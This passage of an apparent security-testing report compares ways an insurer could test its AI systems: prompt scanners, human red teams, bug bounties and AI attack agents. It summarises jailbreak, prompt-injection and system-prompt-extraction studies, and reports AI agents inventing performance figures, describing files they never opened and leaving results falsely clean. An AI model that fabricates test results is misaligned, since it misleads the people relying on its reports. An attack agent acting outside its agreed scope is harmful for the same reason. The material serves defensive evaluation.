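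Scanning can also find malicious model files. Zhou and colleagues describe a scan of public files on Hugging Face that traced how data moved through each file's code. It found 91 malicious models and nine malicious dataset scripts that ran code when loaded, but the number it missed is unknown.

### Secret scanning and internet-wide scans

Demir, Vekaria and colleagues' search of about 10 million websites is the best study of secret scanning because they checked whether the keys they found worked. After excluding the two noisiest search patterns, they found that 21% of the candidate keys did. GitGuardian, which sells scanning, reports far larger totals, but these count all detections, whether or not the keys work.

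Neither source measured recall. The insurer can measure it on its own systems by hiding 20 invented keys in source code, website bundles, logs and support tickets, and counting how many the scanner reports. It should also give the scanner a list of known harmless strings to ignore. *Agentic Security* found that Gitleaks, a free secret scanner, needs such a list from the first day.

The best evidence on internet-wide scans is Xu, Li and colleagues' year of daily probes for open Ollama servers. Their counts were far lower than a count taken from a search engine, but nobody can calculate either method's recall because there is no list of the servers that were actually open. A company could test a scanning service cheaply by opening five decoy servers at addresses it controls and checking which ones the service reports, and how soon.

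A scan of this kind finds only servers that respond on the expected port, and it doesn't show what they are for. Many may be tests or demonstrations, as with the open MCP servers described earlier. The insurer should therefore investigate what data and tools each open server exposes before rating its severity.

### Automated prompt scanners

Three widely used tools send large numbers of hostile prompts to a model and score its answers. According to *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026), NVIDIA's garak has the broadest coverage, with dozens of categories of prepared attack. Microsoft's PyRIT can develop an attack over several turns of conversation and also handles images, audio and video. Promptfoo runs tests that the developer defines in a configuration file, then grades the answers automatically.

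On that description, garak suits a quick check after a model update, and PyRIT suits an assistant that remembers earlier messages. But the paper doesn't test both tools against the same planted flaws, so it doesn't show which would find more. *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks* (2025) compares garak with another method, but only on the 11 of its 33 categories that concern a model's competence, which excludes jailbreaks. It also notes that garak's summary page doesn't show individual failures, so testers need to open the saved file to read the answers.

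*Weakest Link in the Chain* (2025) used garak in a typical way, running 35 attack variants in seven categories three times each on every model. Three tries are enough to find a common failure, but three tries without a failure are still consistent with a failure rate of up to 63%. The study tested models rather than finished products, so its results are weak evidence of how an assistant with its own documents, tools and filters would behave.

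Fixed prompts can find many failures in production. Yang, Zeng and colleagues used them to extract system prompts from 1,064 of 1,200 public applications, but couldn't measure false alarms exactly because they didn't have the real prompts for most of these applications.

*SkillSecurer* (2026) has a stronger design for comparing scanners. The researchers planted prompt injections in agent skills, which are files that tell an AI agent how to do a particular task. They then ran their own scanner and scanners from Cisco, NVIDIA and Tencent on the same files. Every scanner that needed a language model used the same one, and a scan that failed to finish counted as a miss.

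They also checked whether each alarm was about the planted injection or something unrelated in the same file. Without that check, a scanner that flagged every file would appear to have perfect recall. The comparison used only files with planted injections, so it measures misses better than false alarms. The researchers were also comparing their own tool with competitors' tools. The insurer could improve on this comparison by mixing 20 invoices that contain planted instructions with 20 clean ones.

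*Agentic Security* reports that PyRIT often records an attack as failed when the attempt ends in an error, a blocked response or an answer that the scorer can't interpret. Suppose 100 attempts produce two successes and 20 such results. A reported success rate of 2% counts all 20 as failures, but the true rate could be anywhere from 2% to 22%. The review argues that this miscounting is likely to hide serious findings, since a provider may block an answer because the attack was working. The insurer's report should therefore count successes, failures and unscored attempts separately.

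The review also proposes having a second judge check every flagged answer. In its worked example, which uses assumed error rates, 50 of 1,000 attempts succeed. The first scorer flags 330 answers, of which 45 are real successes, and the second judge reduces the list to about 67, of which 38 are real. Precision rises from 14% to 57%, but the second judge misses seven real successes in addition to the five the first scorer missed. The higher precision is not worth the loss if one of those seven is an unauthorised payment. The gain is also smaller if both judges come from the same model family and make the same mistakes.

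Prepared attacks are limited to what somebody has already thought of. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave NVIDIA's safety framework 0% for open-ended testing by outsiders, although NVIDIA runs garak on its models before release. The stated reason was that garak collects known types of weakness, whereas finding new ones requires qualified experts.

### Human red teams

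The best evidence for adaptive testing comes from a study in which attackers got past all twelve defences they tried, most of which had looked almost unbeatable in their original evaluations. Zhou and colleagues explain that the attackers used human red teaming and three automated search methods. The study therefore shows that adaptive attackers find failures that fixed tests miss, but not that people are better than software at finding them. The attackers may also have had more time than the original evaluators, which would make the comparison unfair.

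Zhou and colleagues describe a test of Constitutional Classifiers, which are filters trained on examples generated from a written set of rules. In an estimated 3,000 hours or more of red teaming, no participant found a universal jailbreak, meaning one technique that works across many forbidden requests. This is good evidence that the filters resist universal jailbreaks, but weaker evidence that they resist tricks that work on a single request. The participants attacked a prototype, while the production-traffic figures, including a 0.38-percentage-point rise in refusals, come from an improved version.

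A human tester can notice that the assistant trusts letters from garages more than questions from handlers and build an attack around that, but can't easily repeat the attack hundreds of times. The insurer could have human testers look for new attacks and use a script to measure how often each one works.

### Bug bounties

The evidence for bug bounties consists of individual cases. LiteLLM found the flaw in its key check through its bounty programme, and OpenAI paid a researcher for finding a way around its fine-tuning safeguards. Both were serious flaws in real products, and the companies confirmed them, so they were not false alarms.

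Staff running a bounty programme can count the valid reports, but they don't know how many people looked, for how long, or what they tried without success. If they receive no reports about tenant isolation, the isolation may be good, or nobody may have tested it. The second explanation is quite likely at the insurer, because an outsider can't get accounts at both the car-hire and haulage firms.

The rules also affect what people report. Minimum success rates, such as OpenAI's 50% threshold for third-party prompt injection, may also contribute to the gap in OWASP's data, because a failure that no programme accepts is less likely to reach a public database.

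### AI agents

In *AttackPilot*, Wu, Wen and colleagues (2025) tested a system of agents that carries out four kinds of attack on machine-learning services: membership inference, model extraction, data reconstruction and attribute inference. Data reconstruction is an attempt to rebuild training images. Attribute inference is an attempt to work out something the service wasn't designed to reveal, such as a person's gender. One agent decides which attacks are possible and starts a separate agent for each. Each of these agents chooses a dataset, a model design and settings, runs prepared scripts and writes a report.

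The researchers built 20 image-classification services as targets and ran the agent five times on each. Using GPT-4o, it completed every applicable attack in every run. A general research agent with the same scripts and data had a completion rate of only 26.3%. The researchers also compared AttackPilot with a human expert:

| Attack | What the score measures | AttackPilot | Human expert |
|---|---|---|---|
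| Membership inference | Accuracy of the guesses | 82.2% | 83.2% |
| Attribute inference | Accuracy of the guesses | 72.4% | 74.8% |
| Model extraction | Accuracy of the copied model | 52.0% | 49.2% |

Each run cost about $0.63 and took 17 minutes on average. The expert used a standard tool with its default settings, whereas AttackPilot adjusted its settings for each target. The expert also had the advantage of knowing how the researchers had trained the target. AttackPilot's result is therefore close to what an expert achieves with a standard tool, but it doesn't show what the same expert could do in a week.

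The targets matter more, because they returned a probability for every possible answer, and some also returned embeddings, while the insurer's assistant returns text. None of the targets were language models or production services. AttackPilot's 82% for membership inference can't be used to predict results on large language models, where similar attacks on pretraining data barely beat guessing. However, GPT-4o is much weaker than the leading models of late 2026, so a newer agent would probably do better on the same targets.

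The general research agent sometimes invented performance figures, so it is worth keeping the raw output of every test and checking the agent's report against it. *Agentic Security* describes a similar failure, in which an agent's final report confidently described files it had never opened because its earlier evidence had dropped out of the limited amount of text the model could read at once. In the review's example, a model that can read 200,000 tokens uses 12,000 for instructions, and each stage of the test adds 28,000, so the earliest evidence starts to disappear before the end of the seventh stage. Saving each stage's evidence in a file and passing on only a short summary prevents this.

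The same review reports two other failures that could mislead a customer. Sometimes an agent finished without writing its output file, so the next stage skipped a whole class of vulnerability and the result looked clean. Two customers also got different numbers of findings when they rescanned unchanged code. The review is useful evidence of how these systems fail, but it doesn't establish how many flaws they find. It gives no precision or recall for Inspectra because no complete list of flaws exists for its real targets.

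AI agents have succeeded against real systems. CodeWall's agent did so against McKinsey's, but that is one success, which CodeWall chose to publish and which involves a product it sells. Jailbreaks have been properly measured. Zhou and colleagues describe attacks in which one language model repeatedly rewrites a prompt for another and succeeds within about twenty queries. But none of these studies compared an AI agent with a team of professional testers given the same service, accounts and number of days.

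An agent that can attack a test system can also attack other systems, so its operators need to confine it. *Agentic Security* argues that telling an agent to stay within the agreed scope doesn't enforce that scope, and that code outside the model should check the target of every action before it runs. The insurer can let a testing agent reach only the test copies of its five endpoints and enforce the spending limit at the gateway. The insurer should test both limits itself before the agent starts.

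### Failures and methods compared

In the table below, "measured" means at least one study counted how often the method found the failure. "Cases" means documented finds without a count of misses. "Untested" means the researchers left the combination out or no public benchmark exists for it, and a dash means the studies above give no result. Undisclosed model substitution has no row because testers find it by comparing sampled answers with a reference, which is not one of the eight methods.

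| Failure | Several identities | Ordinary scanners and fuzzers | Secret scans | Internet-wide scans | Prompt scanners | Human red teams | Bug bounties | AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access to another customer's data | Measured | – | – | – | – | – | – | Cases |
| Users who widen their own permissions | Cases | – | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| Ordinary code flaws, such as SQL injection | – | Measured on source code | – | – | – | – | Cases | Measured on source code |
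| Leaked keys | – | – | Measured | – | – | – | – | – |
| Open model servers | – | – | – | Measured | – | – | – | – |
| Prompt injection and jailbreaks | – | – | – | – | Measured | Measured | – | Measured for jailbreaks |
| Leaked system prompts | – | – | – | – | Measured | – | – | – |
| Safeguards removed by fine-tuning | – | – | – | – | – | – | Cases | – |
| Requests built to run up cost | – | – | – | – | Untested | – | – | – |
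| Shared prompt caches | Measured | – | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| Model extraction and membership inference | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | Measured on image models, untested on language models |
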